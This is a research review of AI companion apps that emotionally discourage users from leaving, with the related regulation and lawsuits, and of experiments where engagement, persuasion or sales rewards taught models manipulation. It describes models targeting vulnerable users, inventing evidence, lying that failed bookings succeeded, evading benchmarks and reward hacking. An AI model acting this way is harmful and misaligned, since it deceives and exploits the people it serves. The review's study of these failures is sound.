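In one of the paper's experiments, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. The software then prompted them to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five replies taken from the audit, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of the same five replies or a neutral one, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they would want to stop using the app.

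| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Seconds stayed | Wish to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

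All five replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye did. The curiosity hook had the largest effect, and the paper's claim that manipulation can produce 14 times more messages is based on it. That multiple is so large partly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no further messages. The hook added about three messages and 82 seconds.

Some of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied and found that 75.4% of those people repeated that they were going. Many were polite, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening. Others objected, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?" Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five replies, but it did not make them stay longer. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt or enjoyment kept people there.

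A third experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the curiosity hook with a neutral goodbye after chats of 5 and 15 minutes. The hook was equally effective at keeping people chatting after both. It made them more curious but did not make them expect more enjoyment from continuing. This is the strongest evidence that people did not stay longer simply because the product was better.

The begging and the arm-grabbing made people want to quit the app, warn others about it and, to a lesser extent, see its maker sued. The curiosity hook had no significant effect on any of these, though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that chose its replies by testing them on users would therefore probably keep the hook and drop the begging. Customers' complaints would do little to stop it, because the hook keeps people longest and is among the tactics they mind least.

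In a summary of the work, also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation if they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

Participants in the experiments said goodbye because the software told them to, so some may not have wanted to leave. They had known the companion chatbot, Jessie, for at most 15 minutes, so appeals to guilt were unlikely to affect them much. Such appeals might have a much stronger effect on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. The study also did not measure whether anyone came to harm. A minute and a half of unwanted chat is a minor inconvenience, and the paper lists long-term effects, teenagers and psychological harm as subjects for further research.

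### Evidence that some users benefit

De Freitas and colleagues started looking for harms after their earlier work showed that AI companions can reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. That benefit is a serious defence of the product, especially for people with few others to talk to. De Freitas told Karpas that chatbots could in theory offer these benefits without the drawbacks, and Flourish's score of zero shows that an app can at least let users leave. The loneliness result therefore supports offering these conversations but doesn't justify discouraging users from ending them.

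Some users may also want a clingy companion. Someone who picks a jealous vampire character might be disappointed by a calm goodbye. In such cases, the reply that the researchers counted as manipulation is part of the fiction the user asked for. The audit can't separate these cases from others because the researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI.

### Scripted or learned

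The audit recorded only the apps' messages. De Freitas and colleagues say they do not know whether the tactics came from instructions, from training or from a side effect of training, or whether the designers knew how common they were. The gap between Flourish and PolyBuzz does not reveal the cause, because the apps may differ in their models, prompts and characters all at once.

Each explanation would leave different traces.

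| Where the clinging came from | What would show it |
|---|---|
| An instruction in the company's system prompt | The clinging stops when testers delete the instruction |
| A character description, perhaps written by a user | The same model lets people go when it plays a plain character |
| Training that rewarded longer chats | An earlier version of the model, given the same prompt, does not cling |
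| Imitation of clingy people in novels and online chat | The model already clings before the company trains it for companionship |

A company can test whether its companion app discourages users from leaving because of its prompt or its training. Suppose the app does this in half of the conversations where a user says goodbye. If deleting one line of the prompt lowers the rate to 5%, the company scripted most of the behavior. If the rate stays at 50%, but is only 5% in the version from before engagement training, the model learned the behavior mostly from that training. Outsiders cannot run either test because they do not have the prompts or the old versions.

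A company could also have ended up with a model that discourages users from leaving even if it never scripted or rewarded that behavior. It might have tested several versions on users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and kept the one with the longest sessions. Test records would show which measure the company used to choose, and staff messages might show whether anyone had read the model's replies to users who said goodbye.

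Which of the two risks the case illustrates depends on how the companions came to discourage users from leaving. An instruction telling a companion to make people feel guilty would be strong evidence that the company designed it to exploit users. If the habit came from rewarding long chats, it would have started as an unintended goal. The paper named five of the apps in August 2025, so their makers have had less excuse since then for not noticing such a habit. The tests show that companies could have built companions that behave differently, but not what the companies chose or knew.

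### What the US regulator asked

In September 2025 the FTC ordered companies that offer AI companions to answer questions that bear directly on this. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave them 45 days and covered the period since January 2022. It asked for:

- every way the company makes or plans to make money from its companions, and any link it has drawn between revenue and measures of engagement
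- plans to make chats longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors
- features that "are designed to, or did or are likely to" have that effect
- the minutes users spend per day, for the median user and for the heaviest 25% and 5%
- disclosures about answers or recommendations that a third party had paid for
- how the company trained its models, and the system prompts behind the 25 most popular characters in each age group.

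The wording on features is well chosen because it covers effects whether or not a company intended them. The figures for heavy users would also help show how chat time is spread across users, which Character.AI's two-hour average does not. That average could mean that almost everyone chats for two hours, or that most people chat for twenty minutes and a few for most of the day.

The FTC issued the orders to conduct a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency wanted to protect children while keeping the United States a leader in the industry. The FTC can publish confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so its findings may not show whether a particular company scripted its app's goodbyes.

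### California's narrower law

The July 2025 version of California's companion chatbot bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally", according to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243* (2025). According to a later analysis by the Legislature, amendments "significantly narrow" the bill's requirements and remove outside audits.

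The governor signed the final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* on 13 October 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, companies must tell people that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. They must also have a public procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for directing users to crisis lines. The law adds safeguards for minors and lets people sue for at least $1,000 in damages.

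These rules address the most serious risks, but a companion chatbot can still tell an adult "before you go, I want to say one more thing" as long as the app has made clear that it is an AI. Karpas found that most of the hundreds of chatbot bills introduced in the United States in the previous two years also focus on disclosure. Michal Luria, who helped compile the catalogue of dark patterns, told Karpas that very few users are unaware that they are talking to an AI and that knowing it does not change how they respond. The e-book shoppers who followed a labelled sponsor's advice behaved similarly.

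A ban on emotional manipulation would have been hard to enforce. Regulators would have had to distinguish a sales tactic from a character's personality, and friends often delay each other's goodbyes too. A rule based on behaviour would be simpler. It could require a companion to accept a user's first goodbye unless the user has chosen otherwise, and an inspector could check this with the method De Freitas and colleagues used. A 2026 proposal to expand the law, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300*, deals instead with sexual content and with when a company's duties to minors apply.

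### The suits against Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company in October 2024, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen (2026) traces this and similar cases through the court records.

The defendants argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred all the claims, and that the app was not a product under product liability law. Google also argued that it had not made or distributed the app, and that investing in a company and providing services to it did not make Google responsible. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for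 claims about "ideas or expressions" within it.

A chatbot's plea for the user to stay could be either a design feature or expression. It looks like a design feature if a rule makes every character plead when it detects the word "goodbye", but more like expression if it comes from a jealous character that a user has written. A court might therefore have to determine where the reply came from, which the audit could not do.

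Garcia's case did not get that far. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and she permanently withdrew the suit on 15 October. Other families also settled, as part of what one court filing called a "global settlement" with numerous claimants. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not in the court file. Moen reports that, as of 25 October, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Because of the settlements, outsiders lost their best chance of seeing internal evidence of what Character.AI knew about its companions.

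Lawsuits by states may still produce such evidence. Kentucky's complaint, a fuller version of which became public in October 2026, alleges that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour and notes that the company has added safety measures since the conversations in 2025. In a separate court notice, a coalition of states wrote that the company marketed the app as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Proof of this would meet the knowledge test for firm-designed exploitation, but so far it is only an allegation. Public accounts of these suits centre on self-harm, sexual content and isolation, so even a win for the states might reveal little about tactics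 that merely prolong a chat.

The pressure still led Character.AI to announce in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. A year later the company filed for bankruptcy and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators had frightened off investors, but the company was also spending far more than it earned.

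On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the app, its brand and its models with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Adams said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the new owner was committed to upholding the app's safety standards. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that forty attorneys general had already warned the bankruptcy court that a buyer could reverse the limits on minors, because the company had adopted them voluntarily. Unless the new owner cuts costs sharply, it will need to earn far more than 44 cents a month from each user.

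## Experiments that train models for approval, sales or attention

Researchers who train a model themselves, unlike outsiders studying a companion app, know what they rewarded and can compare the model with its earlier version. Since 2024, several teams have rewarded models for getting thumbs-up clicks, sales or votes, or for changing people's minds, and then looked for behaviour nobody had asked for.

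### Thumbs-up clicks from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained for safety. They placed it in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations. Other language models played the users and rated the replies.

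| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To lie that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | The user taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
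| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the software picked out the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. The model then learned from both kinds through Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits thumbs-up data because it doesn't need two rated answers to the same question. The next round used the updated model.

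Nobody told the model to manipulate anyone, and at the start it behaved well in almost every case, but harmful habits appeared within a few rounds of training. The algorithm produced them by building only on random variation among the model's own replies. For example, if a user is tempted to go back to drugs, most replies might warn against it, but a few might warn more gently and get better ratings. After a round of training, gentle warnings are normal, and replies with no warning get the best ratings.

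Larger models, including Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, developed the same habits. But the researchers built the bad feedback into the simulation, so the experiment shows how training on such feedback affects models, not how often real people give it. They also call the advice setting unrealistic because it assumes that a user who enjoys a first cigarette will rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

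### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Most people would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. The vulnerable users had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging harmful wishes. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while still advising everyone else properly. It also learned this when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible.

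To see why, suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 0.9 and sound advice 0.3, while other users rate encouragement 0.2 and sound advice 0.8.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.790 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.214 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.802 |

Targeting gets the highest rating, so training favours it. But it raises the average rating by only 0.012, which a company watching its overall ratings would hardly notice. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users also scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

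### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write text that a simulated audience would prefer to a competing version. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same electronics product, two campaign statements for the same candidate, or two social media posts about the same news story. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different personalities who chose between the two, and the model was then trained on the winner. In a second version of the method, the model also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave for its choices. El and Zou prompted the models to stay truthful.

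The table gives results for the second version on 1,024 products, candidates or stories that the models had not trained on. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o judged how many messages had each problem.

| Task and problem | Qwen3-8B: win rate | Messages with the problem | Llama-3.1-8B: win rate | Messages with the problem |
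|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful acts | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

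The paper's best-known figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. Because Qwen's starting rate was low, this means that about three more posts in every hundred contained made-up facts. In one of them, the trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing means that about three more pitches in every thousand were deceptive.

The abstract also combines results from different models and methods. It pairs that 14.0% rise with a "6.3% increase in sales", but the training method that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. In the elections task, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama and the 22.3% rise in disinformation comes from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in votes with the same training. The "sales" were choices between two pitches, so they don't show that anyone would have bought more.

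If the test messages count as independent samples, the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is far too large to be due to chance. Most of the other increases are small enough that each could be due to chance. Most of the figures rose, which is some evidence of a general effect, but Llama's social media disinformation fell by more than a quarter. Competition for an audience can therefore make a model less honest, but it doesn't always.

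### Rewards for persuasion and profit

A later experiment, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. It used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A Qwen model with 4 or 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a larger Qwen model, which played the juror. The reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model could check whether the prosecutor had invented any.

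A sceptical juror started at a probability of 0.1, which the smaller model raised by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 after it. The model invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six afterwards. It also pressed the juror more, with phrases like "I urge you to update your belief." The trained models made more false claims even when they tried to sell a house viewing or give nutrition advice, which they had not practised. These are all persuasion tasks, so the effect is narrower than emergent misalignment, in which training on one bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated settings.

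Logical arguments, false evidence and pressure were all among the tactics associated with the largest changes in the juror's belief. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics, so training could strengthen whichever ones the model found most easily.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) rewarded a Qwen model for the profit it made when haggling with another model over goods such as rice and soap. It got better deals and became less honest, although honesty was not part of the reward. Models without this training were not very honest either. When GPT-5.5 knew both sides' price limits and its opponent did not, it scored just over 1 for honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. When the researchers trained the buyer and seller together, bargaining became so aggressive that the two gained less in total than untrained models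 did.

Other researchers are using similar rewards to build better sales tools. *Learning to Sell* (2026) rewards its seller for capturing more of the gains from each deal within set constraints, and after training the seller outscored GPT-5.4 at this task. *RELATE* (2026) trains a model to write ads, with rewards for the share of viewers who respond as the advertiser wants and for the quality and variety of the text. *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (2026) rewards revenue directly and penalises the model for moving too far from its original version. That penalty doesn't depend on whether the model's claims are true.

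### Training that did not clearly increase lying

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* also tried training a customer service model to protect a company's money. The training rewarded Llama-3.1-8B when a conversation ended the way the company wanted, for example with store credit instead of the card refund the customer was owed. The model lied in 51% of such cases before training and in 50% to 53% afterwards, depending on the training method.

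This counterexample is useful but weak. When the researchers rewarded lying directly, the rate rose from 47% to 52% or 55%, which was also within the margin of error. Because even a direct reward had no clear effect, the training may have been too weak to reveal an indirect one. Only 10% of the practice conversations ended the way the company wanted, so the model had few successes to learn from. The researchers caution that other kinds of training could still increase lying.

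### Whether the model knows it is lying

Wei and colleagues tested whether the prosecutor model could recognise its own invented evidence as false. In one case, an 1804 murder trial that followed a ghost scare in Hammersmith, the model had told the juror that nobody reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. As training went on, the inventions became more obvious, yet the model became worse at recognising them. It made more mistakes when asked about a claim in the middle of the trial than when asked about it separately. Some of the false claims were therefore probably errors that training had encouraged, not deliberate lies.

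Williams and colleagues found something similar when they let a trained model write out private reasoning before answering. This reasoning almost always justified encouraging a harmful wish as good for the user, even though the model's training had not involved written reasoning. Such text does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it does not prove intent. But a company that looked for openly malicious reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

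### Prompts, filters and penalties

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm, one of which was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. This had little effect in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, which therefore overstated how much safer the model had become.

They also had GPT-4o mini read the training conversations and discard the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but training still rewarded subtler ways to avoid admitting the error. The model learned to discourage users from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

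Wei and colleagues had more success with a penalty. Giving the model a list of forbidden tactics reduced their use at first, but the effect faded as training continued. The model sometimes identified a tactic as forbidden in its reasoning just before using it. Training the model to recognise invented evidence made it almost perfect at that task but barely changed how it argued.

The researchers then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic in a trial. This cut the use of these tactics by more than half, but the model's persuasiveness rose by only about a quarter. Training the model first on honest arguments by GPT-5.4 mini and then applying the penalty worked best, cutting the tactics by 60% to 72%. These results suggest the 2024 study was partly too pessimistic, since training against a known harm can work if the reward changes too. However, the same judge model set the penalties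 and measured the improvement, so the trained model may have learned some tactics that the judge misses.

### Meta's tests on real users

Two studies from Meta rewarded models for approval or engagement from real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can add to Meta AI's replies. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so they trained a second model to predict which replies would get one. They combined this prediction with scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on at least a million user messages each.

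| Weight of the predicted heart | Hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight also tried to end conversations for no reason, and when one person typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one, and the model learned to say goodbye.

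This is a clear but fairly harmless case of an unintended goal in a test on real users. A reward for approval taught Meta's model to send people away, which is the opposite of what the companion apps did. Rewarding a commercial measure therefore does not always produce an assistant that tries to keep people from leaving.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's stated goal was engagement, which it measured by how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them when they did. Seven of the eight versions it released from August 2024 improved on the one before, by up to 8.8% on the first measure and 19.4% on the second.

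Meta considered rewarding thumbs-up clicks directly but decided they were too easy to exploit. People often clicked at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and rarely when the model asked a useful clarifying question. Nie and colleagues compare this problem to ChatGPT's sycophancy. They used predicted clicks only to help select training examples, and based the main reward on trained reviewers' rankings of how engaging the replies were.

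The scoring model strongly preferred one version, but with that version, people who used the characters used them 2.9% less. Meta responded by limiting how far later versions could raise that score. The limit helps prevent versions that score well but bore users. It doesn't prevent a version from keeping users coming back in an unhealthy way. The paper tracks 12 features of the replies, including length, emoji, preachiness and needless refusals, but not flattery or emotional dependence. Its results show that training can raise engagement without making those 12 features much worse, but they don't show whether the training harmed anyone.

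### From simulated audiences to real products

Simulated people may be easier to fool than real ones. Wei's sceptical simulated juror went from a 10% to about a 96% chance of convicting after three messages from a small model, and few human jurors would shift that much. If lies work better on simulated people, experiments that train models on them will overstate how much a model would learn to lie to real people.

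But simulated audiences can respond much as people do. When El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, the participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% for simulated customers. Human buyers, like simulated ones, often cannot check what a pitch says. One trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description never mentioned the material, and a human shopper would have had no more reason to doubt the claim than a simulated one. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, from about the same time, in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the people who rated them.

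Companies also combine many signals, while most of these experiments used one. Combining signals should help, because a false claim that wins a click may score lower on accuracy, but it did not help enough in Meta's test. Even in the milder version, where helpfulness had seven times the weight of the predicted heart, the share of replies with a goodbye nearly tripled. The GPT-4o update had also combined thumbs-up clicks with other rewards. None of these experiments trained a general assistant on ad revenue, so any prediction about that has to rely on results from similar rewards.

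The finding about the vulnerable 2% matters most for real products and has the least support outside simulation. None of the later experiments described here repeated it. Han and colleagues looked for side effects by reading samples and measuring tone, and they acknowledge that this could miss subtler changes, such as a behavior that affects one user in fifty. Williams and colleagues considered a trial on real people too costly and possibly unethical. A company that already trains on user feedback could check its own records by comparing how the old and new versions of its model reply to people who show signs of dependence or distress. It would have to examine those users separately, because the average rating would barely change.

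## How goals a company chooses can produce goals it did not

A company that adds return visits to a training score chooses to pursue engagement without choosing the habits the model will learn in order to raise that score. Deliberate commercial choices could lead to unintended goals in three other ways. Training a model to mislead customers might make it misbehave elsewhere, paid steering might make it harder to notice steering that nobody arranged, and a side effect that earns money might be expensive to give up. Experiments support the claim about training scores well, partly support the claim about misleading customers, and support the other two only indirectly.

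### A score with two parts

Suppose a company scores each answer by its helpfulness plus w times the chance that the user comes back the next day, where w is a weight the company picks. A short, complete answer has a helpfulness of 1.0 and a 0.30 chance of a return visit. Another answer leaves something out and ends with a hook, such as "Ask me tomorrow about the mistake most people make." It has a helpfulness of 0.9 and a 0.40 chance of a return visit.

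| Weight w | Short answer | Answer with a hook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.70 |

Training favors the hook when 0.9 + 0.40w is greater than 1.0 + 0.30w, that is, when w is greater than 1, even though nobody wrote the hook or asked for it. The example also assumes that raters notice what the hook leaves out and give it a lower helpfulness score. If they missed the omission, both answers would score 1.0 for helpfulness, and training would favor the hook at any w above zero.

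Now suppose the hook works on only 2% of users, perhaps people who are very lonely. It raises their chance of returning from 0.30 to 0.70 and has no effect on anyone else. A company that tried the hook on everybody would see the average chance of return rise by just 0.008, while helpfulness fell by 0.1. On those figures the hook would pay only if w exceeded 12.5, so a weight of 0.5 would look very safe. But for the 2%, the hook pays once w exceeds 0.25. If the model can recognise these users from what they write, a weight of 0.5 gives these averages:

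| What the model does | Helpfulness | Chance of return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses the hook | 1.000 | 30.0% | 1.150 |
| Uses it on everyone | 0.900 | 30.8% | 1.054 |
| Uses it only on the 2% | 0.998 | 30.8% | 1.152 |

Training favours the last policy. The company would see slightly more return visits and almost no change in helpfulness, and would probably consider the update a small success.

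Training with simulated users has produced this kind of targeting, and Meta's test with heart emoji gave a model an unwanted habit with real users. Williams and colleagues got similar results in early trials with a different training algorithm. They conclude that the cause is imperfect feedback, which a more powerful algorithm would exploit better.

A score that combines helpfulness with return visits does not always produce a bad habit. Counting return visits can correct for real faults that the helpfulness score misses, and the company can lower w, the weight on return visits, or subtract points for hooks once it knows about them. But even a small w can be unsafe if a hook strongly affects the people most susceptible to it.

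### From bad advice to unrelated misconduct

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, the first reported case of emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves and advocated wiping out humanity.

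In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked 44 questions likely to draw out malicious or illegal suggestions. Only the copies trained on wrong answers made such suggestions. One copy trained on wrong car advice, when asked for ways to make money quickly, proposed robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying for sales because a lie has to be plausible to persuade a customer.

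Wang and colleagues trace the effect to patterns in the model's internal activity that they call personas. A model trained on vast amounts of text learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Strengthening one of these characters makes wrong answers more likely, so training on wrong answers strengthens that character, including its other habits. When the researchers artificially strengthened a "toxic persona" pattern in ordinary GPT-4o, the model began to misbehave. Weakening the pattern in the copies trained on wrong answers suppressed their misbehaviour.

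Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, in November 2026. They trained eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, leaving out items from the field of training. Their measure is the share of the remaining room for misconduct that training fills:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceives in 50% of cases before training and 70% afterwards has a shift of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Average shifts ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its shift may reflect a loss of competence. Qwen3.8-27B may have shifted so little because the training method reached less of its unusual architecture. When the researchers trained models on good answers to the same questions, the shifts were close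 to zero.

Deception was the most consistent change, rising in every model, though only negligibly in Qwen3.8-27B. It was also the largest shift for nine of the 13 datasets. Gemma-4-31B had a low average shift of 0.079 but a deception shift of 0.425. The standard eight-question test for emergent misalignment can miss this increase. Models trained on one set of wrong maths answers scored zero on the test, although their deception had shifted by 0.31. A company that relied on the test could approve a model that had become considerably less honest.

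Some of this dishonesty is commercial. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained small models on faulty code, maths and medical advice, then pressured them to contradict answers they had given to neutral questions. In one test, a trained model assured customers that a product was healthy, although it had been told that an investigation had found harmful substances in it. Training on faulty material unrelated to sales can therefore lead a model to lie to customers. A company that trains its assistant to sell would need to know whether that training can also make it dishonest in other areas.

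### Sales training and the missing test

No published study appears to have trained a model for ordinary sales and then tested how it behaved in unrelated settings. Domingues and colleagues list 49 datasets from this line of research, and none concerns sales or advertising. The closest subject is probably personal finance advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised a large Llama model's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. This result may not carry over to sales training, because most sales talk is accurate, while risky advice is bad throughout.

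El and Zou did train models to win customers, and their paper's title includes "emergent misalignment", but they looked for misconduct only in the tasks the models had practised. When they used their simpler method, which only trains the model to repeat winning pitches, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its share of sales barely changed. Wei and colleagues tested beyond the trained task, but only on other kinds of persuasion.

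The amount of dishonesty in the training data probably matters. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Those levels are far above the 1% to 3% of El and Zou's sales pitches that misrepresented the product. But Hu and colleagues used a more sensitive test of honesty and found effects at much lower proportions. Adding 1% bad medical data to an ordinary training set cut one small model's honesty score by 25% and another's by 8%. On a different test, the model with the 8% drop showed no clear rise in deception until bad data reached 30%. Ordinary sales training may or may not, therefore, contain enough dishonesty to have these effects.

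How the model learns to mislead people also matters. In most of these experiments, researchers supplied the bad answers, whereas a sales reward would strengthen lies that the model happened to produce. Wang and colleagues partly tested this by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong advice. The misconduct spread, but their scoring rule asked for wrong answers directly. When they rewarded another model for passing real coding tests and it learned to cheat, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Domingues and colleagues cite a later experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which cheating during a company's production training led to emergent misalignment. That experiment is the better analogy for sales, because cheating, like lying to a customer, is a shortcut to a reward that someone set up for another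 purpose.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether training a model to sell affects its answers on other subjects. Researchers could train one copy of a model on honest pitches and another on whichever pitches sold most, using the same products, then compare how the two copies answer questions about medicine, coding and their own mistakes.

### Reasons to expect less spread

Emergent misalignment may be less common than the best-known examples suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. It usually appeared after the model had mastered its task, so stopping training earlier avoided it in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Stopping early may work less well for models trained to sell. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, invented evidence increased along with persuasiveness during training, so stopping early would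 have produced a less persuasive model.

The spread also has limits. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close 822 test questions were to the harmful training data in the original model's internal representation. The farther a question was from that data, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character.

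If they are right, a dishonest sales model should misbehave most in conversations that resemble selling. This is only partly reassuring for a general assistant, because the format that spread most easily was the advice conversation, in which someone asks what to do and the model recommends something. Sales conversations have this format, and so do many conversations with ChatGPT.

Researchers may also be able to block the spread directly. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a small set of internal patterns throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. This supports the persona explanation that Li and colleagues dispute, at least for the model tested. But a company would take this precaution only if it expected the problem, and a team training a sales assistant may not think of its data as harmful.

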